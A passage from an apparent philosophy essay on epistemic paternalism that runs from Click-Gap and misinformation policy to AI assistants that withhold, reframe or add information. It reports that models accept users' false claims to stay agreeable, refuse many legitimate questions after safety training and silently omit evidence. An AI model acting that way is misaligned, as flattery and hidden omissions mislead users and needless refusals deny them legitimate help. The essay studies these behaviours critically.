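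A paternalist could reply that people ought to be interested in some questions, such as how a pandemic disease spreads. Simpson answers that even an important question doesn't deserve all of a person's attention, and that how much it deserves depends on her other interests and aims. She also has to divide her time between finding new information and thinking about what she already knows. An aspiring chess grandmaster might benefit from studying new openings one day and replaying classic games the next. Her coach knows more about chess, but she may know better which kind of work she is ready for. A coach who shows her new material without asking, or hides it from her, pushes her toward one kind of work over the other.

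This objection is weaker when the inquirer's question is fixed. Someone looking for her keys wants to know where they are, and a juror has to decide a charge. Simpson accepts withholding information in cases like the juror's. In other cases, he thinks people usually learn more when they can direct their own inquiry. He supports this mainly with examples from teaching, and experiments are needed to find out how often it is true.

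### Explaining weak evidence in advance

Mustard could have told Peacock about the sighting and explained that the case against Wadsworth was still stronger. She would then have had what she needed to discover the fraud. Joshi recommends this as a less blunt tool than withholding evidence. It is a form of what Begby calls evidential preemption in *Evidential Preemption* (2021). A speaker makes a claim and warns that the listener will meet evidence that seems to contradict it, but that is misleading or that the speaker has already taken into account.

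The assistant's reply to Nadia did this for the sixth trial, so she still has the trial available for any other question.

Begby argues that such a warning can make it reasonable to give the contrary evidence less weight later. If a listener is justified in believing what a speaker says, she is also justified in assuming that the speaker has assessed the evidence properly.

Butzer (2024) replies in *Against Evidential Preemption* that listeners should trust the warning only as much as the speaker already deserves. If a stranger says it is two o'clock, people normally believe her. If she adds that others may say it is four, they should trust her less, because she has told them that there is some disagreement.

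For example, suppose two law professors judge independently, each is right four times in five, and a listener has no opinion of her own. Hearing the first professor makes her 80% confident that he is right. If he adds that his equally reliable colleague disagrees, her confidence should drop to 50% immediately. She won't need to lower it again when she meets the colleague, but only because she already has. If the colleague is instead right three times in five, she should remain about 73% confident. She then sides with the first professor because he is more reliable, and his warning gives her no further reason to.

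Butzer argues convincingly against warnings that merely predict disagreement. But in its remark about the sixth trial, the assistant also gives reasons the user can assess. A missing placebo group weakens the trial whether or not she particularly trusts the assistant.

Preemption misleads when a speaker relies on his audience's trust instead of giving reasons. Butzer discusses a 2015 example in which the television host Bill O'Reilly said that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited, and then offered his own explanations. Viewers who trusted O'Reilly could dismiss Obama's explanation before hearing it, although the remark contained no argument against it. Begby calls the manipulative use of preemption "epistemic grooming". It can protect a false belief from almost any correction, because each new objection seems to be what the speaker predicted.

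An honest warning can also mislead if it is too broad. Suppose four of the eighteen people in the sixth trial reported feeling dizzy in the morning, and the user's father, who takes the same supplement, has recently fallen twice. The trial can't show that the supplement caused the dizziness, but the reports would give her a reason to call his doctor. If the assistant had told her the trial was worthless, she might ignore those reports too. The assistant should say only that the trial doesn't show the supplement improves sleep.

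### Asking as the inquiry proceeds

Even a careful explanation may answer a question the user no longer has. Simpson recommends consulting the inquirer repeatedly, as her aims become clearer. After describing the trials, an assistant could ask whether she is thinking of taking the supplement herself. If she says her father already takes it, the dizziness becomes the most important thing to discuss.

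Ahlstrom-Vij's worry about overconfidence applies less to asking people what they want to know. People may refuse help if accepting it means admitting that they reason badly, but they can answer this question without admitting that. Simpson allows an exception when consultation would probably derail someone's learning, for instance because she has an appetite for misleading information. Frequent questions can also be tiresome, and someone new to a subject may not know what to ask for.

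Simpson concedes that nobody can consult everyone online one person at a time. He suggests that experts instead study what people drawn to misinformation are looking for, and present reliable information in a way that addresses that need. An AI assistant, however, can consult its users individually.

### What an assistant knows about its user

An assistant meets Joshi's first requirement better than most individual experts in one respect. It can consider pharmacology, economics and law in the same answer, so it may notice effects that a specialist would miss. Containment is therefore less of an obstacle for it, though it can still make mistakes in any of these fields.

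Long conversation records might also help with the second requirement. An assistant that has talked with someone for months has more information about that person than a health department has about the millions of people it writes for. But the assistant still has to interpret those records correctly.

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied ten people's conversations with an AI companion, which contained 27,218 messages and lasted up to 120 days. Three AI systems read each person's full history and described how that person thinks, feels and decides. Their descriptions included 86% to 89% of what was in a reference description, but only 56% to 59% of what they wrote matched it. The systems' descriptions also matched one another more closely than they matched the reference, so comparing them would not reveal most of the unmatched entries. Some of those entries may be true,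 since the reference descriptions were drafted by AI models and reviewed by people, and may be incomplete. Still, an assistant that withholds evidence because of a trait it has wrongly attributed to someone is in a worse position than one that treats its description of them as a guess.

The assistant also has to recognize when an old remark matters. Behnam and colleagues found that only 3.4% of a random sample of messages depended on anything outside the current thread, and a model that tried to identify those messages did barely better than chance. When an earlier message mattered, it was often thousands of messages back.

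Remembered facts about a user also go out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tests how models handle such changes, using cases such as a user who once said she cycled to work and later mentions a broken leg. The best standard model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded correctly 55.2% of the time. When the old and new remarks concerned the same fact, such as where someone lives, it identified the change in 92% of cases when asked directly, but resisted questions that assumed the old fact was still true in only 30%. Better memory systems may fix much of this. One that reviewed old entries whenever new information arrived raised a much weaker model's score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

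Helpful answers don't prove that an assistant understands its user. *BASIS* (2026) tested models separately on users' tasks and beliefs, and found that a model could solve the task without an accurate picture of the beliefs. Beliefs about education and personal preferences are probably harder to infer than beliefs about software because they vary more from person to person.

Even with better memory and inference, the assistant would have only what the user had told it. She also knows things from reading books, talking to friends and watching her father cross the kitchen unsteadily, which she has no reason to mention when she asks about her own sleep. The assistant could try to collect more information about her private life, but the loss of privacy would count against the interference under Ahlstrom-Vij's alignment condition. A family doctor who has treated both her and her father might know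 about the falls without asking. If the assistant doesn't know about them, the simplest solution is to mention the dizziness, because she can compare it with everything else she knows.

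## Who may interfere: experts, companies and governments

Suppose the user who asked about the herbal supplement lives next door to a retired pharmacologist who has known her for thirty years. He knows that the sixth trial is weak, and he knows her well enough to predict that she would make too much of it, so he takes a magazine with an article about the trial from her mailbox. He is right about the trial and may be right about her, but it is not his place to decide whether she reads her magazine.

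The neighbor's case shows the difference between being right, being competent to interfere and being entitled to interfere. A person is right if he has the correct answer to the question someone else is asking. He is competent to interfere if he can reliably tell whether interfering would make the other person epistemically better off, and entitled to interfere if the decision is his to make. A judge is still entitled to exclude evidence on a day when she does it badly, but the neighbor isn't entitled to interfere even if he chooses well.

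### What an interferer needs besides expertise

Goldman requires an interferer to be an expert. Croce argues that an expert may interfere badly and that a good interferer need not be an expert. In one of his examples, Joseph, a young mathematician, is working on a problem he knows has been solved, because he wants to understand it thoroughly by finding the solution himself. His supervisor, a leading expert on such problems, tells him the answer before he can say anything. Her answer is correct and she wants to help, but she hasn't considered whether he would learn more without it.

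In another example, Emma hides applicants' names from her biased colleague Frank, just as Kate hid them from Jerry. Emma knows no more about recruitment than Frank does, but she has noticed his bias and thought about how to counter it. Croce thinks the same act would be unjustified if Frank were so suspicious of his colleagues that it would undermine his trust in her.

Experts need curiosity, creativity and intellectual courage, which help them solve new problems in their field. An interferer needs abilities for dealing with another person, such as empathy, sensitivity to what she needs to learn, and the practical wisdom to weigh the benefit of learning it against other considerations. Croce first looks for these abilities in an "epistemic authority", his term for someone who knows more about a subject than a particular person does and is sensitive to that person's needs. An epistemic authority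 needs very little expertise. For example, Croce could be an authority on Scottish history for his mother just by knowing the main battles.

But Joseph's supervisor comes close to meeting even this standard, since she gives him a true answer that he lacked. Croce therefore asks for more. A good interferer must meet three conditions:

- She is better placed than the other person on the matter at hand, if only because she lacks his bias.
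- She decides to interfere through competent judgment, not luck.
- She uses a wide range of the abilities that reveal what would be best for him.

The condition about luck excludes a doctor who tells a patient the truth only by accident. Suppose a patient has asked not to know his test result, but his doctor tells him it was clear. The doctor has read another patient's result, which someone swapped for his, but both happen to be clear.

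Croce extends the account to groups and institutions, drawing on the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Four soldiers on a night watch, each facing a different direction, can be vigilant as a group. A hospital or government department has no will of its own, so it can have such virtues only if its procedures encourage them and the people who design those procedures have them. Croce calls this a first attempt and admits that weighing the reasons gets harder as more people are affected. The problem seems worse than Croce suggests, because Emma's competence consisted largely in knowing Frank. A procedure that applies to a million people can allow for common biases, but nobody running it knows most of those people.

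Croce asks who is "rationally entitled" to interfere, but his conditions mostly describe competence. He could answer that practical wisdom would have stopped the neighbor from taking the magazine, since a wise person would see how strongly its owner could object. That is true, but he would still have to explain why the same objection would carry less weight against a judge.

### Aird's puzzle

People competent to interfere may also be scarce where they are most wanted. In *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, Aird (2022) considers conspiracy theories and misinformation about Covid-19, such as the claim that 5G phone towers spread the virus. He discusses two policies, removing the material and denying a platform to people who spread it. He assumes that epistemic paternalism is sometimes justified and asks who could carry it out on a large scale.

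1. There is some reason to use epistemically paternalistic policies against Covid-19 misinformation, because they could be effective.
2. Whoever enacts such policies should be well placed to act reliably in the best epistemic interests of the people affected.
3. Only institutions such as governments and large companies could enact policies broad enough to work.
4. These institutions are not well placed to act reliably in people's best epistemic interests.
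5. So nobody can enact the policies.
6. So nobody can effectively combat the misinformation.

To support premise 1, Aird cites a study in which sharing of fake news on Facebook fell by 75% after the company stopped fake news sites from advertising. Other studies found that banning prominent figures from social media greatly reduced their reach. These results are about what circulates and don't show how much people's beliefs improved.

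Aird supports premise 2 by comparing an interferer to a garbage collector. Someone who takes that job without any means of collecting garbage fails in the role, and so does an institution that takes charge of people's beliefs without being able to serve them reliably.

Aird bases premise 4 on the institutions' records. Social media companies make money by keeping people on their sites, and Aird expects them to put their duties to shareholders first whenever these conflict with users' epistemic interests. He cites a whistleblower's report that Facebook knew its algorithm was promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory and did not fix the problem. His examples for governments are the manipulated evidence used to justify the Iraq War and China's concealment of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

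He also suspects that the puzzle is unavoidable. If conspiracy theories flourish where institutions are untrustworthy, such policies are most needed in places where nobody should trust the institutions to run them. Places with trustworthy institutions probably have less misinformation to fight.

One of the three objections Aird considers is that individuals can fight misinformation themselves by correcting friends and reporting false posts. He replies that people already do this and misinformation is still widespread. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to rely on individuals alone, but he overlooks organizations that are neither governments nor giant companies.

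Another objection is that removing falsehoods isn't paternalistic, just as silencing someone who is about to lie isn't. Aird answers that misinformation can consist of true statements arranged to mislead, and that some people want to see everything, including falsehoods. His answer succeeds, because removing false material can interfere with an inquiry, as removing true material can.

The last objection is that a government that uses its new powers to silence journalists who expose corruption isn't practising epistemic paternalism, because it is no longer trying to improve anyone's beliefs. Aird suggests dropping the requirement that the interferer aim at improvement, but that would count ordinary propaganda as paternalism. His better reply is that the government can silence journalists only because people gave it that power for a paternalistic purpose, so the danger of abuse counts against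 the original policy whatever we call the abuse.

The argument has two problems that these objections miss. Step 6 doesn't follow from step 5, because Aird allows that other methods, such as independent fact-checking, may work. Premise 4 is also too broad. Courts are part of the state, yet the judge who withheld Keller's robbery conviction acted under public rules and in front of lawyers who could object. Aird's examples show what institutions may do with power over information when they are hard to hold to account. They are a good reason not to let a government or company remove whatever it considers misleading, but a weaker reason to oppose a narrow power that outsiders can review.

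### How Click-Gap worked

In April 2019, Facebook made a much milder change than the ones Aird discusses. Rosen and Lyons (2019) announced in *Remove, Reduce, Inform* that the company would use a new signal called Click-Gap to rank posts in users' News Feeds.

1. Facebook used a map of the links between websites. Sites with many links to and from other sites were near the center, and sites with few links were at the edges.
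2. The ranking system compared each site's position on the map with the number of clicks it received from Facebook.
3. If a site received far more clicks than its position suggested, posts linking to it became less prominent in people's feeds.

Suppose two sites each receive 100,000 clicks a day from Facebook. One is a regional newspaper that thousands of other sites link to, and the other is a seller of miracle cures that hardly any other sites link to. Click-Gap would rank posts linking to the second site lower, though people could still share them and visit the site directly.

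The signal did not test whether a story was true. It could flag an honest local newspaper that started last month and had many Facebook readers but few links, and it could miss a false story on a widely linked site. In *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, Donohue (2023) acknowledges that the signal might favor mainstream media over small publications.

There is also little direct evidence that Click-Gap worked. Donohue cites Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu's *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation* (2018) as evidence that Click-Gap and related measures slowed misinformation, but that study came out seven months before Facebook announced Click-Gap. Castro and colleagues cite the 75% fall in sharing that Aird also mentions, but that fall followed the earlier ban on advertising.

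### Could anyone reasonably object?

Castro and colleagues argue that Click-Gap was paternalistic but permissible. On their definition, an act is epistemically paternalistic if someone does it regardless of what she thinks the other person wants, and just because she thinks it may make that person epistemically better off. Unlike Ahlstrom-Vij, they don't require the act to limit anyone's freedom. In their example, a mother buys a smoke alarm for her son's new apartment without asking him, because she expects him to say no. She seems to be acting paternalistically even though he remains free to leave the alarm in its box.

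They decide whether a company may change its product without asking users by considering whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the change. They compare two of Facebook's decisions. In 2018, the company stopped apps from reading information about events its users attended, because the apps could see other people's private details. This inconvenienced some users but protected others, so nobody had a strong objection. In 2012, Facebook filtered emotional posts out of some users' feeds in an experiment on 689,003 people to see whether moods spread. Those people could reasonably object that the company had used them for research without their permission.

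Castro and colleagues think Click-Gap passes the test. It didn't use anyone as a research subject, and users could still post and follow whatever they liked. Most people want their beliefs to be accurate, so a user who avoided a false belief about vaccines would probably approve if she thought it over. Publishers of fake news could still promote their ideas, though less effectively. Castro and colleagues weigh these small losses against the harm to people who might fall ill because misinformation discouraged vaccination.

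But they consider only complaints from users and from publishers of fake news. The owner of the honest new newspaper could reasonably complain that Facebook had cut her audience because of who linked to her, especially if she had no way to appeal. Her complaint might not outweigh the benefits to public health, but it deserves an answer. Justifying interference by what users would approve on reflection also permits a great deal. Most people would rather not be misled by a weak drug trial either, so the same reasoning could excuse the assistant's silent omission.

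### Whose decision was it?

Donohue rejects the definition that Castro and colleagues use. Under it, a driver who stops at a red light only because he thinks a pedestrian will be better off if he doesn't hit her, whatever she might prefer, would count as a paternalist. The definition also seems to be a bad guide for companies, since one that wanted to avoid paternalism could stop caring about its users and make the same change for profit.

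The point about advice is less damaging than it looks, because a company that acts only for profit may not be paternalistic but can still deserve criticism. The assistant's developer, for example, would deserve it for hiding a trial to protect sales of its own sleeping pill.

Donohue also doubts that Click-Gap fits the definition. Facebook probably had commercial motives too, and it may have been responding to users' wishes. Facebook's *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) mentions the signal in a passage about spam and other low-quality content that users said they disliked. But the post lists misinformation separately, among things that some people might want to see. If Click-Gap reduced both kinds of content, it followed some users' wishes and went against others'.

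For Donohue, the more important question is who has the authority to make a decision. A mother may insist that her young son wear a coat in freezing weather, but it is odd for her to insist on a blue one when he prefers red. In both cases she may be ignoring his wishes for his own good, but the color of his coat is usually up to him. Donohue uses the term "sphere of legitimate agency" for the area in which a person's decisions properly count, and holds that paternalism is wrong when someone takes over a decision in another person's sphere.

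This is close to Bullock's personal sovereignty, but Donohue applies it to decisions that several parties share. Facebook owned the News Feed, but Donohue thinks users and society also had a claim to influence it because it affected what very many people believed. Users also depended on Facebook for things they couldn't easily get elsewhere, such as contact with friends, and had helped make Facebook successful.

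Donohue concludes that users had no specific complaint against Click-Gap, only a general one about their lack of influence over the feed. These claims are hard to combine. If authority over the feed was shared, users could presumably object whenever Facebook exercised it alone. Donohue answers that Facebook had also chosen the previous ranking alone, so users had no special claim to keep it. That explains why users couldn't demand the old feed back, but it doesn't show that Facebook was entitled to choose the new one.

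Both sides would have allowed Click-Gap, but they disagree about what a good result can justify. Castro and colleagues think a change that is beneficial and harmless enough may need no further authority. Donohue thinks a company can make an excellent decision that it had no right to make alone. Donohue's view fits the neighbor's case better, since the magazine's owner can object even if the neighbor's judgment was perfect.

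Later events also show that users who welcomed Facebook's protections had as little say over their end as critics had over their introduction. Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed its published guideline on Click-Gap in July 2025. Its *Content Distribution Guidelines* page lists the removal without giving a reason or stating whether the company had stopped using the signal. Six months earlier, the Associated Press reported in *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025) that the company was ending its fact-checking program, starting in the United States.

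### An AI developer and a private inquiry

Facebook ranked posts that other people had written, whereas an assistant's answers are the developer's own product, so the developer seems to have a stronger claim to decide what those answers contain. A cookbook publisher can leave out recipes with raw eggs without consulting its readers. Similarly, a developer can decide that its assistant will not discuss supplements or will describe only trials with a placebo group.

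The user, however, decides what to ask, how much evidence is enough for her purposes and whether to look further. A cookbook's readers can see what is in it and know that other recipes exist, but the user did not know that the assistant had left out the only positive trial. The developer's authority over its product doesn't extend to deciding, without her knowledge, that she should not consider that trial. A published guideline alone would not be enough, but if the assistant told her in its reply that it leaves out trials without a placebo group, the developer could keep its rule and she could decide what to do about it.

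An assistant can also give users more individual control than a social media feed can. Donohue doubts that users have a right to opt out of measures like Click-Gap, partly because opting out could defeat their purpose, which is to slow the spread of misinformation. In a private conversation, one user's decision to see weak trials doesn't change the answers anyone else receives. She might repeat what she reads, but that is true of anything she learns. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, the company already makes some borderline material less visible to people who prefer not to see it, but it demotes other content for everyone.

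Donohue's reasons for sharing authority over the News Feed apply to AI assistants to varying degrees. Size matters in much the same way. If an assistant with hundreds of millions of users leaves out a trial, very few people may ever hear of it, so the public has an interest in that decision that it wouldn't have in a small company's. Users also have some claim to a share of authority if they contribute to the assistant through conversations that the developer uses to improve it.

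Users probably depend less on an AI assistant than on Facebook. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but a person can change assistants without persuading anyone else to move. She may still be reluctant to lose months of saved conversations, and her employer may allow only one assistant. The harder it is to switch, the less her continued use shows that she accepts the developer's choices.

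Being able to switch assistants easily protects a user only if she knows about the omission and another assistant would answer differently. Suppose an assistant with 60% of the market leaves out small trials, but its rivals mention them. Once the user learns of the omission, she can switch and find the missing trial in a minute. Suppose instead that ten assistants each have a tenth of the market, and all ten leave out small trials because their developers follow the same medical guidelines. She can't find the trial by switching, even though no company dominates. Market share is therefore a poor measure of a developer's power over her inquiry unless we also know how much the assistants' answers differ.

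Competition can also make developers less reliable. If the user hopes the supplement works, she may prefer a rival assistant that praises the sixth trial, so every developer has a reason to please her. This is a version of Aird's worry about shareholders. Easy switching gives her more control over her inquiry but makes any developer less likely to put her epistemic interests first.

A government could require every assistant to leave out weak trials, but then users couldn't avoid the omission by switching assistants, and officials would have the kind of power over information that Goldman warned about. Requiring assistants to disclose such omissions would be safer. Officials would still need a way to detect violations, but they wouldn't have to decide whether the supplement works or what the user should believe about it.

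## How AI assistants withhold, reframe and add information

A developer can disclose only the omissions it knows about. In the supplement example, the assistant read about the sixth trial and decided not to mention it. But a trial can also be lost at several points between the user's question and the reply, without anyone deciding to leave it out.

### Where a selection comes from

Most assistants run on a language model, a program that learns to write by processing a very large amount of text. The developer then adjusts the model using ratings. The model writes two replies to the same question, a person or another AI system picks the better one, and training makes replies like that one more likely. If a rater prefers a short answer about five trials to a longer one about six, the model becomes slightly more likely to leave things out, even if she only dislikes clutter. If both replies omit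 the sixth trial, she probably won't notice, so the omission won't affect her choice.

Ratings can also reward agreement. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models accepted users' false claims to stay agreeable. It also cites evidence that models refuse many legitimate questions, especially after training that emphasizes safety.

Developers also write rules and train their models to follow them. OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. These documents can't cover every case, such as how to report a small sleep trial, so the model has to work out what a general instruction to be accurate or concise requires.

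A system prompt consists of instructions a company places ahead of the conversation. For example, a pharmacy chain could build a chatbot on OpenAI's model and tell it to discuss only remedies supported by large trials. An earlier version of the Model Spec, reposted by the developer site CSDN, says that users may not know about these instructions and may not share the goals of whoever wrote them. It also warns that the system may drop older parts of a long conversation without the user realizing.

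Filters are separate programs that check questions or replies and block some of them. A filter meant to catch questions about overdoses might stop an assistant from reporting how much of the supplement the participants took. An assistant that searches the web usually reads only a few of the results. If the search tool ranks the sixth trial fortieth, the assistant may never read it.

Jackson's definition requires intention, so only some of these omissions can be epistemic paternalism. The pharmacy's instruction could qualify, depending on why the pharmacy wrote it. The search tool's ranking probably doesn't qualify, even though the user gets the same five trials.

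Users are unlikely to notice when an assistant withholds, reframes or adds information. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that assistants now choose much of the information people receive, often in place of a search engine. A page of search results at least shows the titles of articles the user doesn't open, whereas an assistant's reply usually shows only what it used. Some models reason at length before they answer, but according to CSDN's copy of the Model Spec, users may see this reasoning only in summary, if at all. Citations also don't show what the assistant left out. Clark and colleagues describe a study in which even randomly generated citations made people trust answers more.

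### Three requests

An assistant can influence what a user believes by leaving out information, such as the sixth trial, by changing how it presents a fact, or by adding one.

Omar is about to be treated for cancer. Of every 100 patients who have the treatment, 10 die within five years. He asks an AI assistant how likely he is to die in that time, and it replies that 90 of every 100 patients are still alive after five years. The reply is true, and Omar can work out the death rate from it, but the way the odds are presented can affect what people choose. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to imagine choosing between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the outcomes were presented as chances of surviving, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same outcomes were presented as chances of dying.

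An assistant has to state the odds in some form, but Omar had already picked one and the assistant replaced it. This was epistemic paternalism if the aim was to keep the word "die" from making him overestimate the danger, but not if the aim was to spare his feelings, because that would be an attempt to improve his mood and not his beliefs. The assistant could have avoided the question by giving both numbers. A vaguer answer, such as "most people do well," would be worse, because he couldn't recover the odds from it.

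Grace asks an AI assistant to shorten a wedding toast that compares the couple's love to the Great Wall of China, "the only human structure visible from the Moon." The assistant shortens the toast and adds a note that the wall isn't visible from the Moon. Grace didn't ask for a fact check and wasn't trying to find out whether the claim was true. The note therefore interferes very little, and she can ignore it and keep the line.

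The assistant would have interfered considerably more if it had refused to shorten the toast until Grace fixed the mistake. Quietly deleting the line would also have been more intrusive, because the assistant would have made a decision about the toast for her. The deletion would not even have been for her epistemic good, since it would have left her belief uncorrected.

| Request | Does the reply interfere with inquiry? | Did the user consent? | Is the aim a better belief? | Is it epistemic paternalism? |
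|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplement, with a weak trial left out | Yes, because she can't ask about a trial she has never heard of | No | Yes, if the assistant feared she would misread the trial | Yes |
| Omar's odds, in a gentler form | A little, because he asked for the other number | No | Only if the aim was accuracy and not comfort | Borderline at most |
| Grace's toast, with a correction added | Hardly at all | No, though she would probably welcome it | Yes | Probably not, because the interference is so slight |

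### Withholding for other reasons

Assistants withhold a lot of information for reasons unrelated to the user's epistemic good. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, since replaced, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to give a precise recipe for methamphetamine, the full lyrics of a song under copyright or a mayor's personal phone number. These rules protect the public, songwriters and the mayor. A user who received the recipe would gain a true belief, and OpenAI did not object to that in itself.

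One of OpenAI's examples looks much more like paternalism, though the rule behind it protects people other than the user. A 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for a certain candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The approved reply gives him general arguments for the other side but declines to tailor them to him, even though he has consented to persuasion. OpenAI's reason is that otherwise anyone could pretend to be someone else and get a script for manipulating that person.

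The same document says that if a user mentions he is considering joining the Islamic State, the model should discourage him and, where relevant, present the group's ideology as harmful and widely discredited, without lecturing. This gives him information he didn't ask for, partly to correct his picture of the group but surely mainly to keep him from joining. By Jackson's stricter standard, which requires the main motive to be epistemic, this is ordinary paternalism combined with the protection of others.

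Companies also shape answers to protect themselves. CSDN's copy of the Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals. Adding "consult a doctor" to every answer may serve that goal more than the user's. Governments also restrict answers for their own reasons. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require its output to uphold "core socialist values," and when an assistant avoids the Tiananmen Square massacre under such rules, the purpose isn't to make anyone's beliefs more accurate.

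A user often can't tell these motives apart, because a refusal to discuss a drug may read the same whether the developer feared a lawsuit, a crime or a misunderstanding. A company could also describe a self-interested omission as a way to prevent confusion. The most direct evidence of its motive would be internal records, such as its instructions to raters or its recorded reasons for a rule.

### What developers tell their models to do

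OpenAI published a new Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec now has five central values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By that standard, Nadia got a better reply than Ruth, because she heard about all six trials and why one was weak, while Ruth heard about five.

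The new version also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out something users have overlooked, for instance before they send an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Castro and colleagues defended Click-Gap partly by arguing that users would approve of it if they thought it over. If this rule covers information as well as decisions, that defense can't justify silent omissions by an OpenAI model.

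But another part of the document could encourage silent changes. Mowshowitz reports that the new guidance on context tells the model to draw on a user's history and, when possible, to do so silently or naturally. This is harmless when the model uses the fact that someone lives in Ohio, but if it softens Omar's odds because he once called himself a worrier, it has decided what he really wants without telling him. Omar's question would have been a more useful example than many of the new ones, which Mowshowitz complains have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

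OpenAI has restricted selective omission since at least February 2025. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* said that month's version of the Model Spec prohibited selective emphasis to steer users and barred developers from presenting an assistant as neutral while it secretly promotes an agenda. The 2025 versions also told models not to lie "by omission," meaning to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. That rule seems to cover the sixth trial, since a user who isn't told about it would believe that no trial found a benefit. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reported that the new version keeps objectivity as the default but lets the model take a side when a user asks it to.

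Most of these rules are defaults that users can change. According to CSDN's copy of the earlier version, OpenAI put as many instructions as possible at the weakest level of authority to "avoid being paternalistic." Mowshowitz found the hierarchy essentially unchanged in the new version. In a separate explanation, OpenAI said it makes models follow this hierarchy instead of their own view of what benefits society because otherwise the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone on a very large scale.

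Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, goes further on volunteering information. Claude should share relevant information by default unless other considerations outweigh this, such as danger to third parties or a business's legitimate reasons for restricting a topic. It may choose what to emphasize and frame bad news compassionately, but it must not deliberately create a false impression through selective framing or technically true statements. Omar's 90 out of 100 would probably be acceptable under this rule, while the five-trial answer probably would not. The constitution also lists needless caveats and unrequested moralizing as faults. Even when a business restricts what Claude may discuss, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

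The last rule works well for refusals, because a user who is told that an assistant won't discuss a drug can ask a pharmacist. It helps less when Claude leaves out something, such as a trial it considers too weak to mention, and doesn't regard the omission as a refusal.

Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. According to the trade publication THE Journal, this draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above completing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule. These provisions concern what AI systems do more than what they tell people. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it in 2027.

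A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that the US government buys to follow two principles, and that December the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write them into their contracts. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. Under the second exception, disclosure is a remedy, much as a note about the sixth trial would be. But the rules apply only to government purchases, and they don't specify how weak a trial has to be before a model can leave it out of an answer.

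### What assistants do in tests

Written rules describe what developers want, but OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of the behavior this section covers, *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, which measured how well 20 models supported users' ability to direct their own lives. They used AI to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six kinds of behavior. An AI grader started each reply at ten points and deducted some for each fault on a list, so an average of 30% means that replies kept three of their ten points on average, not that the model behaved well 30% of the time.

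One set of messages resembled Grace's toast. Each was a paragraph full of information that included one false claim and made no request. Models scored an average of 30.7% for correcting the error. They typically neither mentioned the false claim nor repeated it as true. Google's models averaged 22.2%, while those from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI scored about 34% to 35%. The paper suggests that training may discourage models from contradicting users without teaching them to endorse users' errors.

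Models did even worse at asking for crucial information missing from a request. They averaged 12.8%, and twelve of the 20 scored under 10%. The exception was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 66.9%. But its score fell with almost any addition to the user's message, even a word limit, so its tendency to ask gives users little protection.

In another test, imaginary students asked for help with a question but told the assistant not to give them the answer. They had consented to withholding, for their own epistemic good, but the typical reply explained every step and then stated the answer. Models averaged 30.5% on this test, which shows that they were also bad at withholding information when users wanted them to.

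The benchmark also shows how hard it is to reward unrequested correction without encouraging models to meddle. In one set of messages, users had strange priorities that the models were supposed to accept, such as wanting numbers that read the same backward even if it lost them money. Anthropic's models had the highest average score for correcting misinformation but the lowest for accepting these priorities, at 23.3%. A general readiness to speak up might explain both results, but the two don't have to go together, since xAI's model corrected misinformation about as well and scored 50.2% on accepting unusual priorities.

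These scores depend on judgments about what good behavior is. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. The AI grader agreed moderately well with their average, at .58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Individual people agreed less with the average of the others, at .32. The researchers also accept that an experienced user may prefer the assistant to guess what she meant and answer immediately rather than ask her. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave quite differently.

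In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts. The models often dropped details that limited a study's conclusions, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalize too broadly. Asking the models for accuracy tended to make them overgeneralize more. This doesn't seem paternalistic, because nobody had decided that readers were better off without the limits. But a reader who never learns that a study included only young men lacks that information whether or not someone meant to hide it.

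Caveats have become rarer, at least in medicine. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou found in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) that 26.3% of answers to medical questions carried a medical disclaimer in 2022, but only about 1% did in 2025. Hardly any of the people affected around the world had a say in the change.

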